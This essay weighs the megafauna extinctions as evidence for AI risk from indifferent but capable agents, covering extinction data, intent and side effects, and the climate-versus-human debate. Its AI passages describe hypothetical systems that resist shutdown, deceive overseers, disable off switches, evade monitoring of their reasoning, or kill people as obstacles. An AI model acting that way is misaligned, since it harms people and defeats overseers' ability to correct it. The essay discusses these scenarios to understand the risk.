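# What the megafauna extinctions show about the danger of capable but indifferent agents

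## The extinctions and the argument built on them

Palaeontologists usually define megafauna as animals with an adult weight of at least about 45 kg, which includes sheep-sized antelopes as well as elephants. Fifty thousand years ago, every continent except Antarctica had many such species, and most of the largest have since died out. Scientists call these losses the late Quaternary extinctions, after the geological period that covers the last 2.6 million years.

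People may have caused many of the extinctions by hunting for food and changing the land. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence cite this possibility as evidence that a more capable agent can destroy others without hating them.

### What disappeared

At least 161 species of mammals weighing 45 kg or more went extinct in this period, according to *The evidence is mounting* (Gammelby, 2024), a press release from Aarhus University in Denmark. The exact number is uncertain. The version of the release on the university's own website gives 151. *Did humans cause the Quaternary megafauna extinction?* (Our World in Data, 2022) gives more than 178 for the years from 52,000 to 9,000 BCE. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024), the review article behind the press release, uses a higher threshold of 100 kg and counts 134 extinct land mammal species.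 Totals also change as palaeontologists discover new fossil species and remove old ones from the list. *Historical and current distribution ranges and loss of mega-herbivores and carnivores*, a 2021 study of Asia's large mammals, puts the loss at about half of all mammal species above 44 kg.

The heaviest animals fared worst. Only 11 of the 57 species of megaherbivores (plant-eaters weighing 1,000 kg or more) survive: three elephants, four rhinoceroses, the common hippopotamus, the giraffe and two species of wild cattle. The other 46 included mammoths, giant ground sloths, huge relatives of the armadillo, and a giant marsupial. Big predators also died out, including the last sabre-toothed cats and the dire wolf, as did giant tortoises and several enormous flightless birds. Very few mammals between 1 and 9 kg disappeared, and plants and invertebrates were almost unaffected. Svenning and colleagues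 regard this bias towards large animals as unique in the last 66 million years.

The late Quaternary extinctions also differ from the great mass extinctions because they were severe only among large animals. The palaeontologist Adrian Lister (2011) points out in *Fifty Thousand Years of Extinction* that an estimated 90% of species died out at the end of the Permian period, and 75% in the extinction that ended the age of the dinosaurs.

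The extinctions were also uneven from place to place. The table gives figures that Our World in Data collected for genera, which are groups of closely related species. A genus counts as lost if it vanished from the continent, even if it survived elsewhere, as horses did after they died out in North America.

| Continent | Large-mammal genera lost | Main period of extinction (years ago) | Estimated arrival of modern humans (years ago) |
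|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 14 of 16 (88%) | possibly 50,000–40,000 | 65,000–44,000 |
| South America | 50 of 60 (83%) | 12,000–8,000 | 16,000–8,000 |
| North America | 34 of 47 (72%) | 13,500–11,500 | 20,000–12,000 |
| Eurasia | 9 of 26 (35%) | 48,000–23,000 and 14,000–10,000, in the north | 48,000–40,000, in Europe |
| Africa | 10 of 48 (21%) | no single period | humans evolved there |

Many islands lost their large animals later still, Madagascar about 1,000 years ago and New Zealand about 600. The staggered dates matter to the argument over causes because people also reached these places at very different times. But the ranges in the table are thousands of years wide, and for several continents they overlap too much to show whether the arrival of people or the extinctions came first.

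Most of the large mammal species that survived also declined. The DNA of living animals carries traces of how large their ancestors' populations were, and Svenning and colleagues report an analysis of the genomes of 139 surviving species. More than 90% had gone through a steep prehistoric decline, starting between 76,000 and 32,000 years ago depending on the region, and none showed a significant increase.

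### Climate, people or both

The argument over causes is about as old as the discovery that species can die out. *The state of the late Quaternary megafauna extinction debate* (2025), a systematic review of 360 papers, traces the idea of overhunting to 1799 and finds that gradual climate change had been proposed by 1832. The Biblical flood was another early explanation. Most researchers still belong to one of three camps.

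One camp blames the climate. The last ice age brought violent swings in temperature and rainfall, and its end transformed the vegetation that many large animals ate. Another camp blames people, mainly for hunting, but also for setting fires that reshaped landscapes and for bringing rats and dogs to islands. A third combines the two, often arguing that a changing climate shrank the herds, as it had many times before, and that this time human pressure stopped them from recovering. Opinion remains deeply divided, although Svenning and colleagues think the evidence now strongly supports a human cause.

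The best-known version of the human explanation is the overkill hypothesis, which Paul Martin, a geoscientist at the University of Arizona, published in 1966 and 1967. Radiocarbon dating had recently made it possible to compare the age of the last fossils with the age of the first human sites. Martin argued that people with specialised hunting weapons spread across the world and quickly exterminated many of the large animals they met. *A requiem for North American overkill* (Grayson and Meltzer, 2003) sets out the reasoning for North America, where some 35 genera disappeared. On island after island, extinctions had followed the arrival of people. The Clovis people, known for their finely made stone spear points, were very probably the first to live south of the North American ice sheets, about 11,000 radiocarbon years ago (roughly 13,000 calendar years). They hunted a wide variety of the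 animals that vanished, and the extinctions happened at about that time. Martin concluded that Clovis hunters had killed off the plant-eaters, and that sabre-toothed cats and other predators then died out for lack of prey. Grayson and Meltzer accept that extinctions followed the arrival of people on islands, but they reject Martin's conclusion for North America.

The overkill hypothesis requires only that hunters killed animals faster than the animals could breed, not that they slaughtered them for its own sake, as the word "overkill" can suggest. Very large mammals breed slowly because they have long pregnancies and few young, which take years to mature.

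### How extinctions entered the debate about AI

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that can make plans to achieve goals, work through multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and act on its surroundings, for instance by creating files or delegating work to other agents, with little or no human oversight. A program that runs a firm's online advertising for a month, deciding for itself what to buy and what to test, is an agent in this sense, while a program that only sorts photographs is not.

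An AI system is misaligned when its goals differ from those its makers or users intended. Suppose the advertising agent's makers wanted sales but rewarded it in training for clicks, and it learned to pursue clicks. It might then spend the firm's budget very skilfully on getting clicks instead of sales, without any ill will towards the firm.

An agent managing an advertising budget does little damage, and somebody can switch it off. The concern is about much more capable systems. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes "loss of control" scenarios, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. Misalignment makes such scenarios more likely, though experts differ greatly on how likely they are.

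Writers on AI risk have often tried to counter the usual film picture of a machine that hates humanity or wants to rule it, and extinct animals help them do this. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) argues that the danger from a superintelligence, an intelligence far beyond the human level, would lie in indifference, not malevolence. One of its examples is the sea mink, a North American animal that hunters drove to extinction although nobody had set out to exterminate it.

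In the *Time* magazine article *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2023) wrote that people may soon share the planet with minds that "care less about us than we cared about mammoths". The article's main example is the more recent extinction of the West African black rhinoceros. Tegmark argued that people wiped out the rhinos because they were smarter and had other plans for the animals' habitat and horns, not because they were "rhino-haters".

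In a broader version of the argument, extinction is only the extreme case. Humans dominate the planet and largely decide whether other species live or die, so people should be careful about building anything that would have the same power over them. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) treats this as the backdrop to much of the concern about AI, and adds that human control over other species has limits.

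Kristopher Purens, a technologist with a doctorate in evolutionary palaeobiology, gave the fossil record itself a larger part in the argument. Purens's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in doing good by evidence and reasoning, bears the title *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity*. It dates from about April 2023 and proceeds in four steps:

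1. Extinction is possible. This was a live question in the 18th century, until the anatomist Georges Cuvier used mammoth fossils to settle it.
2. Intelligent agents can cause it. Extinctions followed people to every continent they settled. Climate is a poor rival explanation, Purens argues, since the animals of the Americas had already survived many similar changes without major losses.
3. Direct competition seems to raise the risk. The losses came soon after people arrived, and fell mainly on large mammals that would have competed with them directly or indirectly.
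4. Some animals resisted. Africa's large mammals evolved alongside humans and mostly survived, and dogs prospered by forming a partnership with people. Purens takes both as grounds for hope about AI.

A commenter extended the argument to humanity's relatives. Perhaps a dozen upright, highly social, human-like species have lived in the last several million years, and only one remains. Purens agreed that the trend was curious but had avoided the record of those species because it is so fragmented.

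The post reasons from what people did to what a superintelligent AI could do, based on the difference in power in each case. Purens doesn't discuss why people killed the animals. Tegmark discusses motive, but his example is a recent one, a rhinoceros. The usual argument from the megafauna combines the scale of the prehistoric extinctions with an account of motive taken from cases like the rhino.

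The comparison is now common enough that critics single it out. Four AI researchers, including Richards and Agüera y Arcas, wrote in *Noema* magazine in 2023 that discussions of the risk often treat it as natural for more intelligent species to wipe out less intelligent ones, with extinctions caused by humans as the most common examples, and they think this inference is a bad one.

### The premises and the two conclusions

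Few of these writers spell out every step. Put in full, the argument has four premises:

- P1: People were a decisive cause of many of the extinctions.
- P2: They acted from ordinary motives, and extinction was not their aim.
- P3: A large capability gap, with nothing to limit use, is what made those motives lethal.
- P4: Advanced AI could have such an advantage over people and care as little about their survival.

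In P1, a "decisive" cause is one without which the species would have survived. P1 is therefore false if climate change alone caused the extinctions, but it can be true on the combined account, provided the animals would have survived the change in climate without hunters. P1 is also a claim about many of the extinctions, not all of them.

P2 is about the extinction of the species. Somebody who speared a mammoth certainly meant to kill that animal, but according to P2, hunters did not want mammoths to die out. The motives P2 refers to are the ones behind most human use of animals and land, such as the need for food and hides.

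The argument needs P3 because ordinary motives do not usually exterminate anything. Sabre-toothed cats also lived by killing large animals, yet elephants and their relatives survived alongside predators in North America for some 16 million years. P3 attributes the different outcome with humans to two conditions that held together. The first was a capability gap, a difference between two agents in their power to get what they want when their aims conflict. The second was that nothing restrained the stronger party, neither a rule nor an owner with a reason to save some animals for later. "Capability" is deliberately broader than "intelligence". *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* notes that intelligence may not be the best explanation of human dominance, which owes much to technology, culture and economic exchange.

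P4 applies this pattern to AI. It is the claim that an AI could both be far more capable than people and have goals that give no weight to their survival. Either condition could hold without the other, since a highly capable AI might give great weight to human survival, and an indifferent one might be too weak for its indifference to matter.

People draw two different conclusions from the extinctions. The weak conclusion is that the absence of hostility does not guarantee safety. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) takes a view of this kind, arguing that catastrophic risk from AI does not require consciousness, hostility or an explicit intention to harm. The weak conclusion needs little evidence, because one sound counterexample refutes the general claim that an agent without malice is harmless. The sea mink would be enough, even if climate alone turned out to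 have caused the mammoths' extinction.

The strong conclusion is that an AI of the kind P4 describes would probably destroy humanity. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares came close to this view on the Clearer Thinking podcast, saying of powerful AIs that do not care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends that "we tend to die as a side effect". A counterexample is not enough to show that this outcome is probable. That requires some idea of how often indifferent agents with a large advantage cause extinctions, and reasons to expect the same of an AI whose advantage over people is like the one hunters had over their prey.

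Even the strong conclusion is conditional. It concerns what such an AI would do if it existed, and a forecast would also need the chance that anyone builds one. Tegmark's best-known line on the subject is also conditional. He argues that "if superintelligence drives humanity extinct", the cause will probably be competence combined with misaligned goals, not evil. A reader could accept this claim about the cause and still think extinction very unlikely.

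## Malice, indifference and side effects

According to P2, hunters did not aim at extinction, and according to P4, an AI might give no weight to people's survival. These claims are easy to confuse, because an agent that ends a species by accident can look just like one that doesn't care about it. But a hunter could care a great deal about mammoths and still help to kill the last of them. The comparison with AI therefore needs to distinguish what an agent wants from how its actions do harm.

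### Attitudes and plans

Malice is wanting another's harm for its own sake. Somebody who poisons a neighbour's dog purely out of hatred acts from malice. Indifference is not caring either way whether another survives. Most brewers are indifferent to yeast. They feed it and keep it warm while it makes beer, then pour it away, because its survival matters to them only for the beer.

Malice and indifference are attitudes, whereas "instrumental" and "side-effect" describe how harm fits into an agent's plan. Instrumental harm is done on purpose because it serves some other goal. Side-effect harm is not needed for the plan, whether or not the agent foresees it. An indifferent agent can do either kind of harm, and so can an agent that cares. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives the case of surgeons who regret the disfigurement but deliberately amputate limbs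 to save lives.

One test of whether an agent intends a harm is whether its act would lose its point if the harm was going to happen anyway. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) turn this idea into a formal definition that researchers can apply to AI systems. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would suit it just as well if that action were guaranteed to cause the same outcome. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if the insurer was going to pay him anyway. The loss of the car is a side effect, since Bob would still start the fire even if the car was going to be destroyed anyway.

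The definition also covers the steps toward a goal. Ward and colleagues describe a robot whose job is to fetch coffee. It has to obtain beans, work the espresso machine, and stop anyone from switching it off before the coffee is ready. The robot could drop that last step if nobody was going to switch it off, so it resists shutdown on purpose, although its only final goal is coffee. AI safety researchers call such steps instrumental goals, and a robot that injured somebody to stay switched on would be doing instrumental harm.

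The simple version of the test can fail when an agent has several motives. Suppose a hunter goes out for meat, hides and prestige, and any two of these would justify the danger but one alone would not. The hunter would still go if the meat were certain to arrive anyway, so the test would wrongly imply that getting meat was unintended. Ward and colleagues, whose own example is a charity donor with several motives, solve this problem by testing outcomes in groups. An outcome counts as intended if it belongs to a group that, if guaranteed anyway, would make the alternative just as good, and if no smaller part of that group would be enough. Meat and hides form such a group for the hunter, while blisters from the walk don't belong to any.

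It also matters whether the agent knows about the harm. Ward and colleagues borrow a case from philosophy in which Louis sets out to kill his uncle, loses control of the car because he is nervous, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted the death and caused it, but he did not intend it, because he did not know who the pedestrian was. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) also treats foresight as a condition of intent, but adds that the law counts a side effect as intended if it was extremely likely, which Jeremy Bentham called "oblique intent". By that standard, Bob did intend to destroy Alice's car. An "unintended" harm can therefore be one that served no purpose or one that nobody foresaw, and arguments about extinction often depend on which it was.

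### Five kinds of harm

The philosopher Warren Quinn distinguished two forms of instrumental harm. In one, the agent benefits from the victim's presence, as a hunter benefits from prey. In the other, the victim is in the way. McMahan (2018), in *Nonresponsible Killers*, illustrates the difference between removing an obstacle and causing a side effect. Someone fleeing a murderer can escape only across a narrow, wobbly bridge where a hiker is standing. Shaking the hiker off to clear the way is killing as a means of escape. Running across while foreseeing that this will shake the hiker off is killing as a side effect, because the runner doesn't need the hiker gone.

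A rough way to tell whether harm is a side effect is to ask how the agent would have fared if the victim had never existed. An agent that uses its victim would have been worse off, and one that removes its victim as an obstacle would have been better off. If the harm is a side effect, the victim's absence would usually have made no difference to the agent's plan.

| Kind of harm | Is the harm part of the plan? | Does the agent know of it? | Example |
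|---|---|---|---|
| Malice | Yes, as the goal | Yes | Poisoning a dog out of hatred |
| Instrumental, victim as resource | Yes, as a means | Yes | Spearing a mammoth for meat |
| Instrumental, victim as obstacle | Yes, as a means | Yes | Shooting a wolf to protect sheep |
| Foreseen side effect | No | Yes | Burning a garage, and with it a neighbour's car |
| Unforeseen side effect | No | No | Building over the last site of a plant that nobody had noticed |

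Unforeseen side effects include harms the agent could have discovered with reasonable care, which are due to negligence, and harms that no amount of care would have revealed.

None of this settles who is to blame. Under the doctrine of double effect, people may sometimes cause harm as a side effect of doing good, even when causing the same harm as a means to that good would be wrong. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the good must be large enough to justify the harm, and plausible versions of the doctrine also require people to keep the harm as small as they can. So the doctrine doesn't excuse a builder who knowingly destroys a species to save a week's work.

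### Mammoths, a flower, wolves and smallpox

The death of a hunted mammoth is instrumental harm, because the hunter needs the animal dead. The extinction of mammoths was a side effect of many such intended deaths, because it was not part of the hunters' plan. Even if the hunters had learned that mammoths would die out in a thousand years whatever anybody did, they would still have wanted to eat that week.

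One could object that even the death of a single mammoth was a side effect, because the hunter wanted meat, not the mammoth's death. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. Some harms are so close to the agent's means that it seems absurd to call them side effects, even though the agent has no use for the harm itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no clear solution. Quinn proposes asking whether the agent deliberately involves the victim in something that serves the agent's purpose, and harms the victim by doing so. A hunter does that to a mammoth, but a builder who drains a marsh doesn't use the frogs there for any purpose.

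The case of the Hawaiian chaff flower is closer to that of the frogs. This shrub grew on the sandy shores of a few remote islands and atolls, including Midway. People built houses, businesses and military installations there and brought in foreign species, and nobody has seen the plant since 1964. The construction did not require its death. This was a side effect, but we can't tell from the plant's disappearance alone whether the builders foresaw it.

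Governments in Europe and North America paid bounties for dead wolves, largely to protect livestock, so a single killing could have two motives. The government saw wolves as an obstacle and would have been glad to find none, while the bounty hunter saw them as income that would stop when they ran out. Some farmers surely hated wolves as well, so malice was also involved. Unlike mammoth hunters, authorities who wanted a whole region free of wolves intended to exterminate the local population.

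Smallpox is the most extreme case. The World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980, after a vaccination campaign designed to eliminate the virus in the wild. The campaign didn't require anyone to hate the virus, and it would have been pointless if doctors had found a way to make the virus harmless. People eradicated smallpox because it was an obstacle to human health, so the eradication was instrumental harm to an entire species, if a virus can be harmed.

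People are now considering deliberate extinction for some animals. Kaebnick, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Deliberate extinction by genome modification*, discuss the New World screwworm, a fly whose larvae eat the flesh of living animals. Authorities have cleared it from North America by releasing vast numbers of sterilised flies, and genetically modifying the released flies could make it possible to eliminate the species. Most of the group, which includes ethicists and conservation biologists, find the case for doing so compelling. Yet they also value the survival of species. They oppose wiping out the mosquitoes that carry malaria, since eliminating the parasite would be enough. They also reject a genetic method for removing invasive rats from islands if it carries more than a negligible risk to the species worldwide. So an agent can exterminate a species deliberately without malice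 or indifference towards it. An AI that killed people because they might switch it off would resemble the smallpox campaign more than the mammoth hunt, at least in structure.

The philosopher Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it, which is a reason to apply such labels carefully. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a runaway trolley that will kill one worker if somebody diverts it. Many people would call the death a side effect if the trolley was diverted to save five other workers, but intended if it was diverted to save a rare wildflower. In both cases, the death does nothing to help achieve the purpose. Likewise, people who deplore the loss of the mammoths may be quicker to conclude that somebody meant it to happen.

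### Hunters who honour their prey

The agents' motives in the cases above are fairly clear, but those of prehistoric hunters are not. Evidence from recent hunting societies suggests that people can kill animals for use without being indifferent to them.

The historian Andrew Isenberg (1996), in a review of *Grateful Prey*, describes Robert Brightman's research on the Rock Cree of Manitoba. According to Brightman, the Cree saw animals as both friends and adversaries. In 1977 he took part in an "eat-all" feast, meant partly to appease the animals and encourage them to reappear. He argues that the Cree of the fur-trade era believed animals came back to life after death. On that view, no amount of hunting could reduce the moose, caribou or beaver. When European traders supplied new equipment and offered goods for furs, hunters killed so many animals that all three populations fell.

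If Brightman is right, the Cree revered the animals but held a false belief about where new ones came from, so their reverence did not protect the animals. The decline would then be an unforeseen side effect of hunting by people who cared about the animals' return. Isenberg objects that Brightman relies on twentieth-century fieldwork to describe much earlier beliefs, and notes that many historians regard the slaughter of the fur-trade years as an anomaly. The anthropologist Shepard Krech made a related argument that Cree and neighbouring peoples did not conserve game widely or consistently, citing repeated depletion of beavers by both Native hunters and outsiders. Feit (2007) sets out Krech's argument in order to criticise it. Moose, caribou and beavers all survive, so the Cree case supports only the claim that reverence and severe depletion can occur together. Such depletion would end in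 extinction if the prey bred too slowly to recover.

This does not undermine P2. Hunters who revered mammoths and hunters who never thought about them would both have acted from ordinary motives, without aiming at extinction. Nor does it undermine the weak conclusion, which requires only that malice was absent.

The problem is the step from P2 to P4, which is about an AI that gives people's survival no weight. If prehistoric hunters cared about their prey but did not know that it was running out, their ignorance explains the extinctions, and a far more capable AI might not share it. If they knew and carried on regardless, the extinctions would be more relevant evidence about an indifferent AI. Bones and spear points are weak evidence of which was true. An agent that did not care would have one less reason to stop, if even people who cared exterminated their prey. This shows that indifference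 removes a safeguard, but not that an indifferent agent with better knowledge would have any reason to do the damage.

### An AI that never thinks about people

In *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth (writing as johnswentworth, 2022) used the extinction of the chaff flower to argue that an AI could kill everyone without considering it. People were building things near the flower and probably weren't thinking about it much, and nobody had a strategy for killing it. Wentworth guesses that more than 99% of the extinctions people cause happen in roughly this way, through large changes to the environment, though the documented causes are more varied. By analogy, an AI might release self-replicating machines, give off enormous amounts of waste heat from its computers, or remove the oxygen from the air because it causes rust and fires.

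Wentworth was criticizing a popular safety proposal, in which people or other systems inspect an AI's reasoning for signs of a plot. If a plan would kill people only as a side effect, the reasoning might contain no plot, and overseers would have to work out for themselves that a long and complicated plan was lethal.

Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied that Wentworth seemed to be mixing up two claims. He mostly agreed with the first, that an AI would kill people because they stood in the way of something it wanted, and not out of malice. He thought the second, that an AI would gain enormous power by accident as a by-product of doing something else, was probably false, because people don't want an AI to seize power and will watch for it. The most obvious reason they might fail to notice is that the AI is hiding it, which requires the AI to think about what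 people will notice.

Shlegeris allowed for an exception at extreme levels of power. Someone building a house on an ant colony can succeed without thinking about the ants' resistance, even if the ants coordinate. Wentworth answered that this was exactly where they disagreed, and that the gap need not be very large. In a political dispute with a few dozen people of well below average intelligence, Wentworth would find the one or two officials who mattered and talk to them. The opponents might manage a small protest, probably in the wrong place, which Wentworth could ignore.

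They also disagreed about whether people could find out an AI's plans were harmful by asking it. Shlegeris suggested asking the AI, every five minutes if necessary, questions such as whether people would be happy with the results of its proposed action. He argued that a dangerous AI would probably be able to answer correctly well before it was powerful enough to kill everyone by accident, so a wrong answer would probably be deliberate. Wentworth doubted that the answer would reflect what the AI knew. A language model that has learned only to continue text might give a reassuring reply without any deception, because such replies usually follow such questions. He added that people might be happy with an outcome only because they had failed to notice its worst effects. Shlegeris still thought that a model trained to give answers that people rate highly would have to think about deception to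 be dangerous.

Other commenters questioned whether an AI could be both brilliant and oblivious. Donald Hobson expected a superhuman AI to track the important consequences of its actions, so it would know that removing the oxygen would kill humanity. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that as long as people can still switch an AI off, it has to avoid easy plans that would give it away, such as asking for more resources. He argued that whatever leads it to avoid those plans amounts to thinking about how to deceive people.

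A commenter called leogao sorted the possibilities into three:

1. The AI causes human extinction on purpose, because this helps it to avoid shutdown or reach some other goal, and it tries to get around oversight.
2. Extinction is a side effect that the AI foresees but doesn't care about.
3. Extinction is a side effect that the AI does not foresee, either through negligence, as with the chaff flower, or because even an AI trying its hardest to protect people could not have predicted it.

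This list is useful because each case needs a different remedy. If an AI foresees the deaths and doesn't mind them, a reliable way to get it to report what it knows would help. Finding one is a research problem called eliciting latent knowledge. Such a method would be useless for harms the AI has not foreseen, and it could also change the AI's behaviour. As leogao noted, an AI that expected people to shut it down after an honest report would have a reason to disable the off switch, or to choose plans whose effects it could not foresee.

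Shlegeris's argument is more convincing for any AI that people still supervise. Unlike the flower, which could not inspect the building plans, people can at least try to inspect an AI's plans. Wentworth's scenario becomes plausible if the capability gap is so wide that nothing people do could affect the plan. Even then, if Hobson's objection holds, such an AI would be more likely to foresee the deaths and disregard them than to overlook them.

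### Sorting AI risks by intent

All of these questions are about the AI's own plan. In *TASRA*, a classification of large-scale risks to society from AI, Critch and Russell (2023) ask instead about the intentions of the people who make it. They ask in turn whether a single group is accountable for the technology, whether that group expected a major impact, whether it expected a substantial risk, whether it intended harm, and whether it was acting for a state. The answers give six types of risk.

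| Type | How the harm comes about | Nearest kind of harm, from the makers' side |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Diffusion of responsibility | No single group is accountable | Side effect of many separate plans |
| 2. Bigger than expected | Makers did not expect a major impact | Unforeseen side effect |
| 3. Worse than expected | Makers expected a major impact but not a serious risk | Unforeseen side effect |
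| 4. Willful indifference | Makers expected the risk and went ahead for profit or influence | Foreseen side effect |
| 5. Criminal weaponization | Criminals or other non-state groups intended harm | Malice or instrumental harm |
| 6. State weaponization | A state intended harm | Usually instrumental harm |

In one story about willful indifference, a company finds through automated testing that it can gain users by getting people to cause problems for each other that only the company's tools can solve. Some employees complain, but the company never finds it convenient to change a profitable strategy.

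The same disaster can be classified differently depending on whether we consider the AI's makers or the AI itself. Suppose a well-meaning company builds an AI to improve the economy, and the AI kills people because they are in its way. Critch and Russell would class this as "worse than expected", since the company neither intended nor foresaw harm. From the AI's side, it is instrumental harm. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) addresses this difference by including the AI itself among those who might intend to kill.

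The mammoths' extinction most closely resembles diffusion of responsibility, which Critch and Russell compare to a "tragedy of the commons", where many people ruin a shared resource although none of them wants it ruined. They imagine a "production web" of automated companies that trade with one another and eventually need nothing from people. Each company pursues some mixture of profit, size and market share. Together they use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people depend on, although none has human extinction as its goal.

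## People or climate: the evidence across continents

According to P1, many of the vanished species would have survived if people had never reached them. Nobody can rerun the last 50,000 years without people, so researchers compare places and periods in which climate and human presence changed separately, and check which change the extinctions followed.

### What each explanation predicts

For about a million years, the Earth has alternated between long ice ages and shorter warm periods in cycles of roughly 100,000 years. The last ice age ended about 11,700 years ago. *Homo sapiens* spread out of Africa during that last cycle, so the human and climate explanations are hard to separate, but they make different predictions.

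| Question | If the climate was decisive | If people were decisive |
|---|---|---|
| Where were losses heaviest? | Where temperature and rainfall changed most | Where animals had least experience of humans |
| When did they happen? | During severe or abrupt changes in climate | After people arrived, whatever the climate was doing |
| Which species died out? | Those whose habitat shrank, including plants and small animals | Large, slow-breeding animals, even adaptable ones |
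| What happened in earlier ice ages? | Similar losses | No similar losses |

The combined explanation predicts the worst losses where hunting and climate change coincided. It fits P1 only if hunting stopped the herds from recovering, not if hunters finished off animals that were already dying out. The two cases would leave very similar fossils.

Extinctions are also hard to date. Few animals become fossils, so the youngest known fossil of a species is almost certainly older than its last living member, a bias palaeontologists call the Signor–Lipps effect. DNA preserved in soil suggests that mammoths survived long after the most recent dated mammoth bones. A species may therefore have met people even if its last known fossil is older than the earliest known human site in its region.

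### Timing, size and earlier ice ages

Svenning and colleagues conclude that people were the main cause of the extinctions and that the climate had little influence. They base this partly on timing. They find that in regions no earlier human species had reached, well-dated extinctions always happened around or after the arrival of *Homo sapiens*. Most of the losses in Australia and New Guinea had ended about 20,000 years before those in the Americas began, so no single climatic event could have caused both. Some American species survived until 7,000 to 5,000 years ago, well into the fairly stable climate of the present warm period.

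Some of the most precise dates come from a fungus that grows on the dung of large plant-eaters. Its spores collect in lake mud, so a drop in spores between layers suggests fewer animals nearby. At several North American sites, the spores decline between about 14,000 and 13,000 years ago, before the Younger Dryas cold spell. In north-eastern Australia, they decline about 41,000 years ago, when the climate was fairly stable. But at sites in south-eastern Brazil and the Peruvian Andes, the decline overlaps with a change in climate. Svenning and colleagues reply that these changes were no worse than many others the animals had survived.

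They also reject the "blitzkrieg" version of overkill, in which hunters spread across a continent and killed off its megafauna within centuries. In South America, sites where people killed megafauna span about 10,000 years. A slow extinction is consistent with P1, which doesn't depend on how fast people acted. But it makes the human explanation harder to test by dates alone, since an extinction at any time in the 10,000 years after people arrived would seem to fit.

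The bias towards large animals is easier to interpret. Among mammals, excluding species that lived only on islands, less than 1% of species under 1 kg have died out in the last 129,000 years. The figure rises to about a third for those between 45 and 100 kg, just over half for those between 100 and 1,000 kg, and more than 80% for anything heavier. Hunting would produce this pattern, because people preferred large prey and large animals reproduce slowly. Earlier climate changes also caused extinctions, including those of European trees and Atlantic molluscs, but did not disproportionately affect large animals.

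A change in climate could still be harder on large animals than on small ones. Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2021) argue that the Younger Dryas shortened the growing season in North America. This would have favoured deer and moose over mammoths and ground sloths, which needed a more varied diet or bred more slowly. So the size bias doesn't rule out climate, but a climate explanation requires the last change to have affected animals differently from earlier ones.

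That is hard to believe of the whole world. Svenning and colleagues point out that the northern ice sheets were largest in earlier ice ages, some of which were also colder, and that abrupt temperature swings have been typical of ice ages for at least 1.5 million years. Megafauna survived these conditions without comparable losses. Stewart and colleagues respond that the Younger Dryas combined strongly seasonal sunlight, a rapid rise in carbon dioxide and vegetation changes that took less than a century in some regions. This combination may have been uniquely harmful in North America, but it came tens of thousands of years too late to explain the extinctions in Australia.

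Many of the lost species were also adaptable. Mastodons, distant relatives of elephants, ate bald cypress twigs in Florida, where the trees are still plentiful. Their tusks show that they matured at younger ages in the last thousand years before they died out, which researchers would not expect of hungry animals. Horses died out in North America but have thrived there since people brought them back. The continent therefore suits horses now, though it may not have during the Younger Dryas.

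### Comparing regions statistically

If climate change caused the extinctions, the regions where the climate changed most should have lost the most species. Sandom, Faurby and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change*, using 177 mammal species of 10 kg or more that disappeared, globally or from a whole continent, between 132,000 and 1,000 years ago. They divided the continents into 229 countries and parts of countries, and calculated the share of large mammal species that each had lost.

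They measured climate change by comparing temperature and rainfall at the height of the last ice age, about 21,000 years ago, with those of today, and by estimating how fast an animal would have had to move to stay in the same climate. To represent human influence, they sorted the regions into three groups by their history of hominins, meaning humans and their extinct relatives. The first group was sub-Saharan Africa, where hominins first evolved. The second was much of Eurasia, where Neanderthals and other early humans lived long before *Homo sapiens* did. The third included Australia and the Americas, where *Homo sapiens* was the first hominin to arrive.

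This three-way grouping accounted for 64% of the variation in losses between regions, compared with 20% for the best combination of climate measures. Combining the two accounted for only slightly more than the human grouping alone. No part of sub-Saharan Africa lost more than 13% of its large mammal species, while Uruguay lost 78%, even though Africa and South America had similar changes in climate. California lost 21 species, or 53%, despite a relatively stable climate.

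Climate mattered only in Eurasia, where losses were greater in places that had warmed more. Sandom and colleagues suggest that humans could still explain this pattern, because cold may have kept early humans out of the far north, making it a refuge for large animals until modern humans arrived. They also argue against the idea that climatic stress made hunting deadlier. If it had, they would expect the link with climate to be strongest in the Americas and Australia, where they found none.

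The 64% figure needs some caution because the human measure has only three values, which largely follow the boundaries between continents. If something else made African animals hardier than South American ones, its effect would be counted as an effect of human history. Neighbouring regions also share many species, so the 229 regions are not independent tests. Sandom and colleagues corrected for this in a second model, and human history remained significant.

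Andermann, Faurby and colleagues (2020), in *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity*, looked at when species died out instead of where. They estimated extinction dates for 351 mammal species of all sizes over the last 126,000 years, then tested how well different factors could reproduce the fall in the number of species. Human population size reproduced it with 96% accuracy and global temperature with 64%. A model that assumed a constant extinction rate reached 59%, and the difference between it and the temperature model was not statistically significant.

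The 96% is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the human population and the total number of extinctions have both risen over time, and two rising curves can match closely even if neither causes the other. The results for separate continents are more informative. In North America, the extinction rate jumped between 21,000 and 11,000 years ago, which overlaps with the arrival of people. The best-supported model for Africa shows no jump. In South America, the estimated date of the jump ranges from 35,000 to 8,000 years ago, which is too wide to reveal much about the cause. Two models fitted the Australian data, and only one includes an early jump, between 65,000 and 44,000 years ago.

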